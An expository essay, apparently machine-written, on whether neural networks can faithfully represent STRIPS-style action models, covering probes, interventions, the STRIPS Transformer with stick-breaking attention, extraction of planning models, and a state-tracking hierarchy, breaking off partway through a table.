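# Whether neural networks can faithfully represent actions and state changes, and what this means for controlling them

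## What would it mean for a neural network to represent actions and state changes faithfully?

An action model describes how actions change a world. For each action, it specifies the conditions the action requires and the facts it makes true or false. Symbolic AI, which programs computers with explicit facts and rules, has used such models since about 1970. Planning programs search them for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. In contrast, a neural network trained to continue sequences of words, game moves or commands learns from examples without being given the rules. It still often continues sequences correctly, and to do that reliably it must somehow account for what the earlier steps changed.

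Whether a neural network represents actions and state changes by forming something like an action model matters in practice as well as in theory. People can check a written action model line by line and use it to work out what will happen after a sequence of actions that nobody has tried. They can do this with a trained network only if something inside it plays the same role and they can find it.

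### States, actions and the STRIPS rule

In a simple example, a door connects a hall and a study, and one person can open the door, close it and walk through it. Four statements describe this world: the door is open, the door is shut, the person is in the hall, and the person is in the study. Each statement is an *atom*, which is either true or false, and the *state* is the set of atoms that are true at a given moment. The starting state is {shut, hall}. The actions are as follows.

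| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| open-door | shut | open | shut |
| close-door | open | shut | open |
| enter | open, hall | study | hall |
| leave | open, study | hall | study |

This notation takes its name from STRIPS, a planning program for a robot that Nilsson and Fikes described in *STRIPS* (1970). Their states were sets of statements in first-order logic, and a theorem prover checked the preconditions. Most current work uses a simpler propositional version, which Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, set out formally. A domain consists of a set F of atoms and a set A of actions. Each action a has three subsets of F: its preconditions pre(a), its add list add(a) and its delete list del(a). Someone can take the action in state s if every atom in pre(a) is in s, and the next state is

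s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

In words: remove the deleted atoms, add the added ones, keep everything else. (Núñez-Molina and colleagues put the additions first, which makes a difference only if an action has the same atom on both lists.)

A *trace* is a sequence of actions, and it is valid if each action's preconditions hold when it is taken. The trace open-door, enter, close-door is valid from {shut, hall} and ends in {shut, study}. The trace open-door, close-door, enter is not valid, because the door is shut when the person tries to enter.

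One can carry the state forward step by step or search back through the trace for each atom when it is needed. The backward search looks for the most recent action that added or deleted the atom; if there is none, the atom still has its starting value. Both methods give the same answers, and a network might use either. Núñez-Molina and colleagues define valid traces through the backward search, but they leave the starting state out of the definition, so a precondition that no earlier action has added or deleted counts as met. A network can't memorise the states except in tiny worlds. Four atoms have sixteen subsets, of which only four can arise in the door world, but a hundred atoms have about 10³⁰.

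### What an action leaves alone, and what it changes indirectly

Walking into the study does not close the door. The STRIPS rule guarantees this because it keeps every atom that the action does not name, but in ordinary logic it does not follow from a description of the action's effects. McCarthy and Hayes drew attention to this difficulty in 1969. The *frame problem* is how to describe what actions do without also listing everything they leave unchanged. *The Frame Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example with two rules, that painting an object gives it a colour and that moving an object gives it a position. If someone paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden, we can infer its new position but not that it is still blue, because the rules do not rule out that moving an object changes its colour.

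The obvious fix is to add a rule, called a frame axiom, for each pair of an action and a property it does not affect. The door world has sixteen pairs of actions and properties, and eight of them need a frame axiom. In a building with a hundred doors, nearly all the pairs would need one. Nilsson and Fikes avoided these axioms by listing only the relations an action affects and assuming the rest stay valid. Logicians have since found other solutions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

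People who write rules have solved the problem of making facts persist until something changes them, but a neural network comes with no such guarantee. It has to learn to keep representing an open door as open through ten or ten thousand steps that have nothing to do with the door, and whether it has learned this is an empirical question.

The *ramification problem* concerns the indirect effects of actions. *Reasoning about Action and Change* (Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) credits it to Finger in 1987, and the frame problem to McCarthy and Hayes. Suppose the study has a window, and there is a draught whenever the door and window are both open. Opening the door then causes a draught only if the window is open. A plain STRIPS action has fixed lists of effects, so the modeller must either write two versions of open-door or use a richer language with conditional effects. Each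 time the modeller adds a fact that depends on others, as the draught does, they must also revise every action that can affect it.

A tidier method, which Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues describe, divides the atoms into basic ones, which actions change directly, and derived ones. The successor rule updates the basic atoms, and standing laws ("draught if and only if door and window are open") then determine the derived ones. Nilsson and Fikes used a version of this in 1970. If their program had inferred from the positions of two boxes that they were next to each other, it stored the inference with those positions and treated it as invalid once either position changed. Researchers now also test language models on such indirect effects.

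No list of preconditions for opening the door covers every case, because it might be locked or swollen with damp, or someone might be leaning on it. Logicians call this the qualification problem. It means that a network can only be faithful to some stated action model, which is itself a simplification of the world. An experimenter who invents the domain has the correct model, but someone studying a language model trained on text about real doors has no correct model to compare it with.

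### Networks, probes and interventions

A sequence model takes its input as *tokens*. In the simplest experiments each action is one token, and in language models a token is a word or part of one. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and computes further vectors from it. These intermediate vectors are its *activations*.

A recurrent network keeps one fixed-size vector, the recurrent state, and updates it with each token: h′ = f(h, token). This has the same form as the successor rule, with h as the state and the token as the action, but h need not contain anything that resembles atoms.

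A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, keeps a vector at every token position instead of carrying a single vector forward in this way. It revises these vectors through a fixed number of *layers*. Each layer adds its results to the vector already there, and this running sum is the *residual stream*. *Attention* moves information between positions. Each position produces a query, a key and a value from its current vector. Multiplying the query at position i with the key at an earlier position j gives a score. The scores determine how heavily each earlier value is weighted in the combination that position i receives. A layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel with different queries and keys. In the door world, a head at the token "enter" could give nearly all its weight to the latest open-door or close-door, which is the backward search described above.

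To test whether the activations contain a fact, researchers train a *probe*, a small, usually linear classifier that predicts the fact from the activations, such as whether the door is open. The probe has to be simple because a powerful one might work out the answer from the raw trace by itself, and its success would reveal little about the network. Even a linear probe can find patterns by luck when the vectors are long, so careful researchers compare it with a probe trained on random labels.

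Even when a probe succeeds, the network may not use the information the probe found. To test whether it does, researchers make an *intervention*, which means they change the activations and observe the output. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) discusses a 2017 study in which Radford and colleagues trained a recurrent network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One neuron tracked whether the review was favourable. When the researchers held that neuron at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they held it at one, it wrote positive text. Similar methods later recovered a board position from Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on lists of Othello moves. Intervening on a transformer can be harder because many layers may read from and write to the same residual stream, so a change at one layer may have no lasting effect unless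 the experimenter repeats it at others.

### Three standards of faithfulness

"The network represents the actions faithfully" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them often passes for evidence of another.

- *Behavioural*: the network accepts exactly the valid traces.
- *Encoding*: its activations encode the state, so that a simple probe can read each atom after each action.
- *Causal*: changing that encoding changes the network's behaviour in the way the action model predicts.

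A system can have a perfect record of behaviour without any internal state. Li and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards from a lookup table of move sequences. It would be odd to say that such a program has a model of the game. For the door world, a table of all 1,398,100 action sequences of up to ten steps would return the right verdict on any test within that length, but it would have no entries for longer sequences.

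Correct behaviour on traces of every length does not show that a network represents state changes faithfully either. A network could judge any trace correctly by searching back, at each action, for only the facts that action requires. The action close-door requires nothing about where the person is, so at that position the network would not have retrieved the person's location, and a probe there might well fail to find it.

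A network can also encode the state correctly without using it. Suppose a probe reads "open" and "shut" perfectly from the activations, but the output depends on a shortcut that allows someone through the door only straight after open-door. In the sequence open-door, enter, leave, this network rejects the last step, although the door is open and the activations encode that it is. Li and colleagues give an abstract example in which one part of a network's activations contains the world model and the output depends only on the other part.

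The causal standard requires more than an immediate change in behavior. Suppose an experimenter overwrites "shut" with "open", and the network now accepts "enter". That is encouraging, but under the action model the network should also refuse "enter" again after a close-door, and the person should not have changed rooms in the meantime. *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026) distinguishes holding a variable in the state from advancing it correctly.

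A network can also do well on interventions and badly on behaviour. For example, a network might lose track of the door after thirty steps, but always produce output that follows what its activations encode. People can see each mistake in the encoding and correct it there. This network may be better for control than one that makes no mistakes but has activations people can't interpret.

### The 2025 criteria for a world model

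Li and colleagues wrote their criteria to settle arguments in which people used "world model" in different senses. Their set-up splits a network in two. The first half, f₁, turns the input into activations, and the second half, f₂, turns activations into output. The activations contain a world model if some simple function g, typically a linear probe, maps them to a simplified description of the world, and this description agrees with the one people would give by looking at the world directly. Approximate agreement is enough. Further conditions exclude trivial cases and grade the result:

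- The model is *learned* if no equally simple function could read the same description straight from the input.
- It is *emergent* if no simple function could read it from the output, so that the task did not force the network to have it.
- It is *causal* if the description determines some aspect of the output, as with the mood of the reviews, and *causally complete* if it determines the entire output.
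- It is *local* if all this holds only for some inputs, which is the most that Li and colleagues expect of general-purpose systems.

In the door world, the first two conditions can both exclude the door's position. In any valid trace that starts with the door shut, openings and closings alternate, so the number of openings minus the number of closings is 1 when the door is open and 0 when it is shut. This difference is a linear function of the input, so a linear probe that finds the door's position on such traces has not found anything the network needed to learn. (If people could also "open" a door that was already open, this count would fail, and a successful probe would be more informative.) If the network's task is to list the permitted next actions, the door's position is also not emergent, because the list contains close-door exactly when the door is open. The person's location is a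 better test. While the door is shut, the only permitted action is open-door, whichever room the person is in. An ideal output then doesn't reveal the location, but the network must still retain it.

These criteria cover the representation of states. Li and colleagues explicitly do not require a network to simulate the results of actions, and they leave criteria for that to future work. In STRIPS terms, the criteria test whether the network represents s, not whether any part of it computes s′.

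*A Calibrated Test of Internal Action Maps* (Yang, 2026) tests whether actions correspond to operations on a network's activations. For each action, Yang fits a map of the form A(h) = Wh + b to pairs of activations from before and after the action. Yang then checks whether the map works on objects left out of the fitting, and whether applying two such maps in sequence gives the network's actual activations after two actions. The network was Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, and the world consisted of containers that an action could empty or fill with one of four colours. Error is measured relative to the distance the activation moved, so a map that leaves the activation unchanged scores 1.

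At layer 28 of 36, a probe read the container's state with 83% accuracy, against 21% for random labels, and interventions there shifted the output towards the intended state. The fitted maps did much less well, with a mean error of 0.52 for one action and 0.81 for two in succession. Ignoring the first action gave a lower error (0.69) than composing both. In two earlier layers the single-action maps fitted better, but interventions had no detectable effect. So the state at layer 28 was readable and affected the output, but there was no reusable map of this type for the actions.

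Yang's test recovered the maps almost perfectly from an artificial system built to contain exact ones, so the test can succeed. But the experiment covers only one model, and only maps of one form at the last token of the prompt. A transformer that searches back through the text does not need such a map, and Yang does not rule out operations that work through attention or across several tokens. Still, the experiment shows that evidence of an encoded, causally active state is not enough to establish an action model.

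### What counts as control

ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, defines controllability as the property of an AI system that allows a controller to intervene in its functioning. To be controllable, a system must be able to present its state to the controller and to accept and carry out the controller's instructions. "State" here means the state of the AI system, not of the world it deals with, although an encoding of the world inside the activations would be part of both.

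For networks that follow a changing world, it is useful to define controllability somewhat more broadly, as people's ability to foresee, detect, correct or restrict what a network does. The encoding standard is enough for detection, since an operator can tell that a network has lost track of the door if a probe reads "open" while the door is shut. Correcting the error by overwriting the activations also requires the causal standard. Foreseeing the error before anyone runs the trace requires either tests that closely resemble the trace or some understanding of how the network computes its answers. Restriction may require nothing from inside the network, because a separate program that holds the action model can block any "enter" whose preconditions fail, provided that it has the right model and accurate information about the real state.

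### How a trace can be unfamiliar

A network's performance on traces like those in its training data is the easiest thing to measure and often the least informative. The harder cases are *out-of-distribution* traces, which can differ from the training data in several ways.

- It can be longer. Núñez-Molina and colleagues trained most of their networks on traces of up to 50 actions and tested them on traces of up to 200. Staying correct on the longer ones is *length generalisation*.
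- It can have an unusual order or mix of actions, such as forty openings and closings in a row from a person who never walks through. Núñez-Molina and colleagues drew valid and invalid actions equally often for training, whereas half of their test traces were valid throughout and the other half went wrong only at the last action.
- It can begin from a state that no training trace began from.
- It can involve new objects, or familiar objects in new combinations. Yang fitted maps on four containers, used a fifth to choose settings, and tested on two more.
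- It can contain irrelevant material between an action and the moment when its effect matters. When Yang inserted 64 tokens of neutral text, the error of the single-action maps at layer 4 rose from 0.30 to 0.43.

A longer trace usually also has longer gaps between an action and the step that depends on it, so a tester who sees a failure at 200 steps cannot tell from that alone whether the length or the gap caused it. To separate the two, the tester has to construct traces deliberately, for instance by comparing a 200-step trace in which the door last moved at step 199 with a 50-step trace in which it last moved at step 1.

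## Can a transformer hold an exact model of actions, and can that model be read out?

A transformer can provably hold an exact action model of a propositional STRIPS world. Whether training finds such a model and whether people can then read it are empirical questions. Most of the evidence comes from Núñez-Molina and colleagues, who presented the full version of their study in Lisbon in July 2026. They trained two kinds of transformer on action sequences, then tried to extract from each a list of preconditions and effects that an ordinary planning program could use.

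### One lookup per precondition

An atom's value depends only on the last action that added or deleted it, so the backward search is enough to check a whole trace. The check takes one lookup for each atom that an action requires, and the trace is valid if no lookup ends at an action that deleted the atom.

No lookup depends on the result of another, so attention can do them all in parallel in one layer. This suits a transformer, which has a fixed number of layers and can't add one for every action in the trace.

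The STRIPS Transformer, the first of the two architectures, is built to do exactly this. It has one attention head for each atom, and for each pair of an atom and an action it stores three numbers between 0 and 1. The query is 1 if the action requires the atom, the key is 1 if the action affects the atom in either direction, and the value is 1 if the action deletes it. The door world, with four atoms and four actions, needs 48 such numbers. On the trace open-door, close-door, enter, the head for the atom "open" works with these:

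| Position | Action | Query (requires "open") | Key (affects "open") | Value (deletes "open") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open-door | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | close-door | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | enter | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying the query at position i by the key at an earlier position j gives a score S(i, j), which is 1 if action i requires the atom and action j affected it. Several earlier actions may score 1, and the head has to pick the latest. The usual way of turning scores into weights, called softmax, gives equal scores equal weights, so it can't pick the latest without extra information about positions. The STRIPS Transformer uses *stick-breaking attention* instead:

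w(i, j) = S(i, j) × (1 − S(i, j+1)) × (1 − S(i, j+2)) × … × (1 − S(i, i−1))

The weights w(i, j) are like pieces of a stick of length 1. Going backwards from the position just before i, each position j takes a fraction of what is left equal to its score S, and the length of that piece is w(i, j). A position with a score of 1 takes all that remains, so older positions get nothing.

The head's output at position i is the sum of w(i, j) × value(j) over the earlier positions. It works as an alarm: 1 means that the last action to affect the atom deleted it, so action i is not allowed. Two more steps combine the alarms. The first merges the heads, so that an action is invalid if any of its preconditions fails:

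y(i) = 1 − (1 − y₁(i)) × (1 − y₂(i)) × … , with one factor for each atom

The second step merges the positions in the same way, so a trace is invalid if any of its actions is invalid. When all the numbers are 0 or 1, both steps are a logical OR.

### The trace worked by hand

The last action of the trace, enter, requires "open". Both earlier actions affected that atom, so both scores are 1. The head works backwards, so it reaches close-door first and assigns it the full weight of 1. The weight for open-door is then 1 × (1 − 1) = 0, and the alarm is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. No earlier action moved the person, so the head for "hall" outputs 0.

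The other two actions raise no alarm. Nothing comes before open-door. Close-door also requires "open", but the only action before it is open-door, which did not delete that atom. The alarms for the three actions are therefore 0, 0 and 1, and the verdict on the trace is 1 − (1 − 0)(1 − 0)(1 − 1) = 1, which means the trace is invalid.

Suppose training has brought the keys only to 0.9, so every score of 1 becomes 0.9. At enter, close-door gets a weight of 0.9, open-door gets 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and 0.01 of the stick is left over. The alarm is 0.9 × 1 + 0.09 × 0 = 0.9, which is still clearly an alarm. Softmax would have split the weight evenly between the two actions and ended at 0.5.

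Scores of 0.9 do cause errors on longer traces. If someone opens and closes the door repeatedly, each action is valid, but from the third onwards each also gives a little weight to an older action that deleted the atom it requires. This raises an alarm of about 0.09 per action, and the final OR accumulates these alarms. After ten valid actions the verdict is 0.53, which is above one half, so the trace is wrongly judged invalid. Núñez-Molina and colleagues avoid this by rounding every parameter to 0 or 1 after training. A key of 0.9 becomes 1, which removes the small errors that would otherwise accumulate.

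They prove that this architecture can represent any propositional STRIPS model exactly. If the parameters are set to the zeros and ones that encode the model, the network classifies every trace, of any length, as the model does. The preliminary version of the study also contains a theorem in the other direction. If the rounded network classifies every possible trace correctly, then the action model read from its parameters accepts the same traces as the hidden one. Nobody can test every possible trace, but a perfect score on a large random sample is evidence that the two models accept the same traces.

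### Stick-breaking attention in language models

*Scaling Stick-Breaking Attention* (Tan, Courville and colleagues, 2024) used stick-breaking attention, which was not invented for planning, in language models with one and three billion parameters. The fraction to break off is the usual product of query and key, squashed into the range from 0 to 1. The weights need not add up to 1, so a head can attend to nothing. The preference for recent positions also supplies information about order, so the models omit the position signals that transformers normally need.

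One of their tests closely resembles keeping track of a door. A sequence assigns values to a set of variables, then repeatedly queries a variable and overwrites its value, and the network has to recall the latest one. A small two-layer network could do this with up to 128 variables using softmax, and with 192, the most they tried, using stick-breaking. When they plotted the attention weights of a smaller softmax network, they found it attending to a value that the sequence had since overwritten.

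The language models did slightly better than matched softmax models on standard benchmarks, averaging 64.1 against 63.3 at three billion parameters. But they were slower to train, and the one-billion-parameter model processed 29% fewer tokens per day than with an optimised softmax implementation.

### Why STRIPS falls within reach

The STRIPS Transformer follows from a more general result about what attention can compute. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) studies an idealised transformer in which each head attends to exactly one position. If each position attends only to earlier ones and the network has no positional encodings, such transformers recognise exactly the *star-free* languages. A *language* here is any set of sequences, such as the valid traces of a domain.

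A language is star-free if it can be built from single symbols and the empty sequence by joining sequences end to end, taking unions and taking complements, without a repetition operator. The set of sequences that alternate open-door and close-door, starting with the first and ending with the second, is star-free because it can be described as the sequences that do not begin with close-door, do not end with open-door and never have the same action twice in a row. The set of sequences that consist of one symbol repeated an even number of times is not star-free, because no such description can separate even from odd at every length. A light with a single toggle button would need that distinction. Plain STRIPS has no toggle, since each action has fixed effects, and Lin and Bercher proved in 2022 that the valid traces of a STRIPS domain always form a star-free language.

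Yang and colleagues proved their result with the help of B-RASP, a small programming language whose only data are rows of zeros and ones, with one entry for each position. Any B-RASP program compiles into a transformer of this idealised kind, and any such transformer can be turned back into a program. The lookup for "open" takes one line:

Y(i) := ▶ⱼ [ j < i, Q(i) ∧ K(j) ] V(j) : 0

The program finds the last position j before i where action j affected the atom and action i requires it, and returns the value at j. If there is no such position, it returns 0. The STRIPS Transformer is this program with the logical operations replaced by arithmetic, so that gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, can adjust the parameters.

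All of this concerns what parameters exist. It would be just as true if no training run had ever found them.

### What training finds

The second architecture is a standard decoder, the type of transformer used in language models, with ordinary learned queries, keys and values and no head reserved for any atom. Núñez-Molina and colleagues ran it with stick-breaking attention and with softmax attention. Softmax attention needs a position signal, so they tried two common encodings. Sinusoidal encoding adds a fixed wave pattern to the vector at each position, and rotary encoding rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position.

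They used five classical planning domains, each in two sizes:

- Blocksworld, in which a gripper stacks blocks (five or eight)
- Ferry, in which a boat carries cars between ports (five or eight cars)
- a sliding-tile puzzle (five or eight tiles)
- a maze (5×5 or 7×7)
- Logistics, in which vehicles deliver packages within and between cities (three or five cities)

The larger Blocksworld has 128 different actions. Each network trained on 100,000 traces of up to 50 actions. The test traces had up to 200 actions, except in the large maze, where the limit was higher.

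Each trace starts with artificial setup actions that give the initial state, either as a single token that stands for one of 50 or 100 whole states or as a series of tokens that each set one atom. The trace may also end with artificial *test actions*. For example, test-open requires "open" and changes nothing, so it is allowed exactly when the door is open.

A test trace counts as correct only if the network's output is correct for every action in it. A network with 99% accuracy on each action and independent errors would pass only 13% of traces with 200 actions. To pass 99.8% of them, it could make only about one error per 100,000 actions.

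In eight-block Blocksworld, the decoder with stick-breaking attention passed 99.8%, while the softmax decoders passed 23.7% with sinusoidal positions and 36.3% with rotary positions. What the softmax decoders had learned did not carry over to longer traces. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) analyses this problem for different classes of planning domain.

The next table compares the two architectures on the larger version of each domain, with 100 starting states. The figures are percentages, averaged over three training runs. "Plans" is the share of planning problems that a standard planner solved correctly using the action model extracted from the network.

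| Domain | STRIPS Transformer: test traces | STRIPS Transformer: plans | Decoder with stick-breaking: test traces | Decoder with stick-breaking: plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 8 blocks | 99.6 | 91 | 98.5 | 100 |
| Ferry, 8 cars | 93.0 | 88 | 96.8 | 100 |
| Sliding puzzle, 8 tiles | 85.5 | 69 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Maze, 7×7 | 42.8 | 15 | 99.9 | 99 |
| Logistics, 5 cities | 85.1 | 38 | 97.8 | 100 |

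The architecture covered by the theorem does worse almost everywhere. In the large maze, when the traces set the starting state atom by atom, it correctly classified only 15.8% of the training traces and 2.1% of the test traces, and the planner solved no problems using the model read from it. An exact solution exists for that maze too, but gradient descent did not find it.

The STRIPS Transformer does better with more data. In eight-block Blocksworld it performed poorly with fewer than 50,000 traces, even on the traces it was trained on. Núñez-Molina and colleagues suspect that a larger and more varied set makes training less likely to get stuck in a poor solution. The decoder passed 90% of the test traces after training on 5,000. Having a separate head for each atom evidently makes the trained network easy to read but harder to train, so building in the right structure doesn't guarantee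 a faithful network.

### Two ways of reading out the model

Once rounded, the STRIPS Transformer's parameters form a table of each action's preconditions and effects, so reading out the action model takes no further experiments. An action's preconditions are the atoms whose query is 1. The action deletes atoms whose key and value are both 1, and adds atoms whose key is 1 and value is 0.

In the preliminary version, Núñez-Molina and colleagues trained ten networks with 200 traces from a domain with three actions, a, b and c. Nine recovered the domain exactly. The tenth learned one extra precondition for a and one extra added atom for c, and it passed 83% of the test traces. Anyone comparing the learned actions with the correct ones can see both errors and fix them by hand, which is impossible for a network that scores 83% but has no readable model.

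The decoder's weights can't be read in this way, so its action model has to be inferred from its outputs, using the test actions. After the trace open-door, for example, one can check whether the network accepts each of test-open, test-shut, test-hall and test-study as the next action. If it accepts only test-open and test-hall, its outputs imply that the state is {open, hall}. Comparing the states before and after an action gives the action's effects. The atoms that are true every time the network accepts an action are candidates for that action's preconditions.

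A planner can then search the extracted model for a route to any goal. Using the models extracted from the stick-breaking decoder, the planner solved every problem in Blocksworld, Ferry, the sliding puzzle and Logistics, in both sizes. The starting states and goals had not occurred in training. Solutions to the eight-tile puzzle averaged about 40 moves, and the longest had 94.

Planning also exposes errors that random traces miss. In eight-block Blocksworld, the STRIPS Transformer passed more test traces than the decoder (99.6% against 98.5%), yet 9% of the plans made with its model contained a forbidden action. A random trace seldom includes the one case where a model is too permissive, but a planner searches for short routes, and a forbidden action that the model allows often makes a route shorter.

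In the decoder's few failures, by contrast, the planner found no plan at all, which suggests that the extracted model forbade some actions that the real domain allows. The worst result was on the large maze with 50 starting states, where the network passed practically all test traces but the planner solved only 64% of the problems. With 100 starting states, the planner solved 99%. Perhaps a coincidence looks like a rule when there are too few situations. For example, if someone only ever opened the door from the hall, being in the hall would look like a precondition of open-door.

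### When the extracted model is better than the network

Most surprisingly, a softmax network that failed on long traces yielded a STRIPS model that worked on them, even though Núñez-Molina and colleagues extracted the model using only short traces. The stick-breaking decoder also did worse than its extracted model, though the gap was smaller. With only 1,000 training traces, the decoder's accuracy on long tests was still below 90%, but its extracted model already gave perfect plans.

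The network answers correctly about short traces, which are enough to show what each action requires and changes. Once those answers are in STRIPS form, the rule for computing the next state is exact for traces of any length. The extraction adds the assumption that the world follows STRIPS rules, and the network may never have learned this.

The extracted model is useful in practice because people can use it without the network, but it is much less useful as evidence about the network. It describes the network's behaviour on short traces but predicts the wrong behaviour on long ones, so it can't be what the network computes. Someone who used it to predict what the network would do after 150 actions would often be wrong, and couldn't tell this from the quality of the plans.

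Building a symbolic model from a network's answers is an older idea. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, applied it to recurrent networks that accept or reject strings. The goal was to extract a finite automaton, which is a set of states with an arrow out of each state for every symbol. An established learning algorithm called L* proposes an automaton after checking whether the network accepts particular strings. The method then compares this automaton with a coarse map of the network's internal vectors to look for a string on which the automaton and the network disagree. L* uses each such string to propose a better automaton.

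For networks trained on random ten-state automata, the extracted automata agreed with the networks on at least 99.8% of random strings, including strings of 1,000 symbols. The method also caught errors that ordinary testing had missed. One network recognised simple email addresses with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but within seconds the method found that it also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. For networks like that one, which had learned something more complicated than the intended rule, the extraction ran out of time and produced large, inaccurate automata.

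An automaton needs a separate entry for each whole state, which limits its use for planning. Eight blocks can form 394,353 arrangements of towers. A STRIPS model covers them all with 81 atoms and 128 actions, because each action's definition includes only the few atoms it involves.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, work from a transformer's weights instead of its answers. They first rewrite a small, conventionally trained transformer as an equivalent program in a language related to B-RASP. They then remove every part of the program that has almost no effect on the network's predictions. For a network that finds the most frequent character in a string, this reduced the program from 16 million lines to three. They count an extraction as successful if the short program matches the network's predictions on at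 least 90% of inputs.

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, some network stayed correct on inputs longer than those in training for eight algorithmic tasks and 14 formal languages. The method worked on networks for all eight of these tasks and nine of these languages. It failed on the other three tasks and three languages, where no network generalised. Huang and colleagues did not study planning domains, but if the pattern holds there, a softmax network that fails on long traces contains no short program to find, even though a correct STRIPS model can be extracted from its answers. A readable model extracted from the weights is therefore better evidence of what is inside a network than one extracted from its answers, but so far this is possible only for small networks with simple tasks.

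### Who names the atoms?

Núñez-Molina and colleagues describe the extracted models as interpretable. All of them are interpretable in the sense that a person can read the list of actions and see what each one requires and changes. But to understand the list, the person must also know what the atoms stand for.

Latplan, an earlier system, learned a model of actions that a planner could use but people could not read. Asai, Kajino and colleagues (2021), in *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space*, trained it on unlabelled pairs of images that showed a puzzle before and after a move. One network compressed each image into a row of zeros and ones, and others grouped the changes into actions with preconditions and effects. A standard planner could use the result, and in one case it found an optimal 14-step solution to a sliding puzzle. People could follow a plan because Latplan could turn each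 state back into a picture, but the bits had names like z16 and z87, so nobody could have checked by reading the model that an action was right to require z36.

The STRIPS Transformer has a similar problem because it learns its own atoms, one for each head. The test actions help people match these atoms with the real ones, but Núñez-Molina and colleagues could not translate all of them. An atom can be untranslatable even when the learned model is correct. Suppose that one head in the door world learns an atom W, which open-door and leave add and close-door and enter delete. Suppose also that enter requires W and "hall" instead of "open" and "hall". This model accepts the same traces as the original, because whenever the person is in the hall, W is true exactly when the door is open. But right after the person walks into the study, the door is open and W is false. If they then close the door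 and reopen it, W is true. The world is in the same state both times, so W has no translation into facts about the door and the person.

The theorem about reading the model from the network allows this, since it guarantees a model with the same valid traces but not necessarily the same atoms. Such a network is flawless by the behavioural standard, but someone who used W to check whether the door was open would sometimes get the wrong answer.

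The stick-breaking decoder avoids the problem because the experimenters give it the names of the atoms. Every atom in the domain has a test action, and the network has to compute whether the atom is true to predict when that action is allowed. Although the training data consist only of actions, each labelled test action in effect gives the network the value of one fact, so the study doesn't show that a standard transformer learns by itself which facts make up its world.

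In eight-block Blocksworld with 100 starting states, the decoder passed 87.1% of long test traces when trained without test actions and 98.5% when trained with them. When the traces set the starting state atom by atom, which also gives the network the names, the figures were 95.1% and 99.8%. Núñez-Molina and colleagues think that training with test actions leads the network to track each atom separately. The decoder can learn most of the behaviour without test actions, but then people can't use them to query its state.

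### Beyond small, grounded worlds

Every action in these experiments is *grounded*, meaning that it names particular objects, and the network treats it as a single symbol. Before training, putting block 1 on block 2 and putting block 1 on block 3 are unrelated symbols to the network. A ninth block would add actions the network has never seen, so it would need retraining. People who write planning domains use *lifted* actions, such as "put x on y", which cover any number of blocks.

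Learning lifted actions is possible in other settings. SIFT, a symbolic algorithm by Geffner and two other colleagues, learns them from action traces alone. But its running time grows exponentially with the number of action types, so it can't handle a domain that presents 128 grounded actions as 128 types. *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* (Reiter, 2026) trains a neural network to recover lifted actions when it is given the full state at each step but not which objects an action involved. That is nearly the reverse of the problem here, where the network is given the exact action and must work out the state.

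The worlds are also small and deterministic. An action always has the same effect, nothing changes unless an action changes it, and the record of what happened contains no mistakes. Dropping any of these conditions would weaken the link with star-free languages, and the proof that an exact model exists would no longer apply as it stands.

The training data are also unusual because they include invalid actions, labelled as such, and the network learns to classify whether each action could come next. Ordinary next-token prediction gives only examples of what did come next. A language model may be trained on thousands of stories in which people open doors before walking through them, but few of those stories list the actions that were impossible at that moment. SIFT shows that valid traces alone can be enough to learn an action model, at least for an algorithm designed to learn one. The results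 with labelled examples don't show whether a transformer trained by ordinary next-token prediction would learn one.

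## Which kinds of state change can a network compute at any length?

In a STRIPS world, whether an atom is true depends only on the last action that affected it, and attention can look that action up. A light with a single toggle button is different, because its state depends on whether the button has been pressed an odd or even number of times. The shell game, in which someone keeps swapping identical cups with a ball under one of them, is harder still with enough cups. A network with a fixed number of layers can follow some of these changes through a sequence of any length and almost certainly cannot follow others. Whether it can depends on the type of change, the architecture and, to a surprising degree, how the network rounds its numbers.

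### Updates as products

We can treat an action as a function that takes each state to the next. Two actions in a row also form such a function, called their product. A door that people can open or close has three functions: open (O), close (C) and do nothing (N). O and C each override whatever came before, and N changes nothing. The product of the sequence O, N, C, C, O, N is therefore O, so the door ends up open whatever its starting position.

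The set {O, C, N} is a *finite monoid*, a finite set with a rule for combining any two members into another member, where grouping makes no difference and one member does nothing. Multiplying out a sequence of actions gives a single action that takes the starting state to the final one. Any world with finitely many states can be described this way. This includes worlds where actions are sometimes forbidden, if a forbidden action leads to an extra "failed" state that no action leaves.

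Since grouping makes no difference, a computer doesn't have to process the actions one at a time. It can multiply neighbours in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on, reducing 1,024 actions to one in ten rounds. A transformer also works on all positions at once, so its success depends on whether its layers can provide as many rounds as the task needs.

### Four levels of difficulty

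*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts state tracking into four levels according to how an update changes a variable.

| Update | Line of code | Everyday action | Mathematical name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written once | `let x = 4` | breaking a seal | r-trivial |
| Overwritten | `x = 2` | setting a thermostat to 20 degrees | aperiodic |
| Updated from itself | `x = x + 5` | pressing a toggle button | soluble |
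| Swapped between variables | `x, y = y, x` | two people changing seats | general finite |

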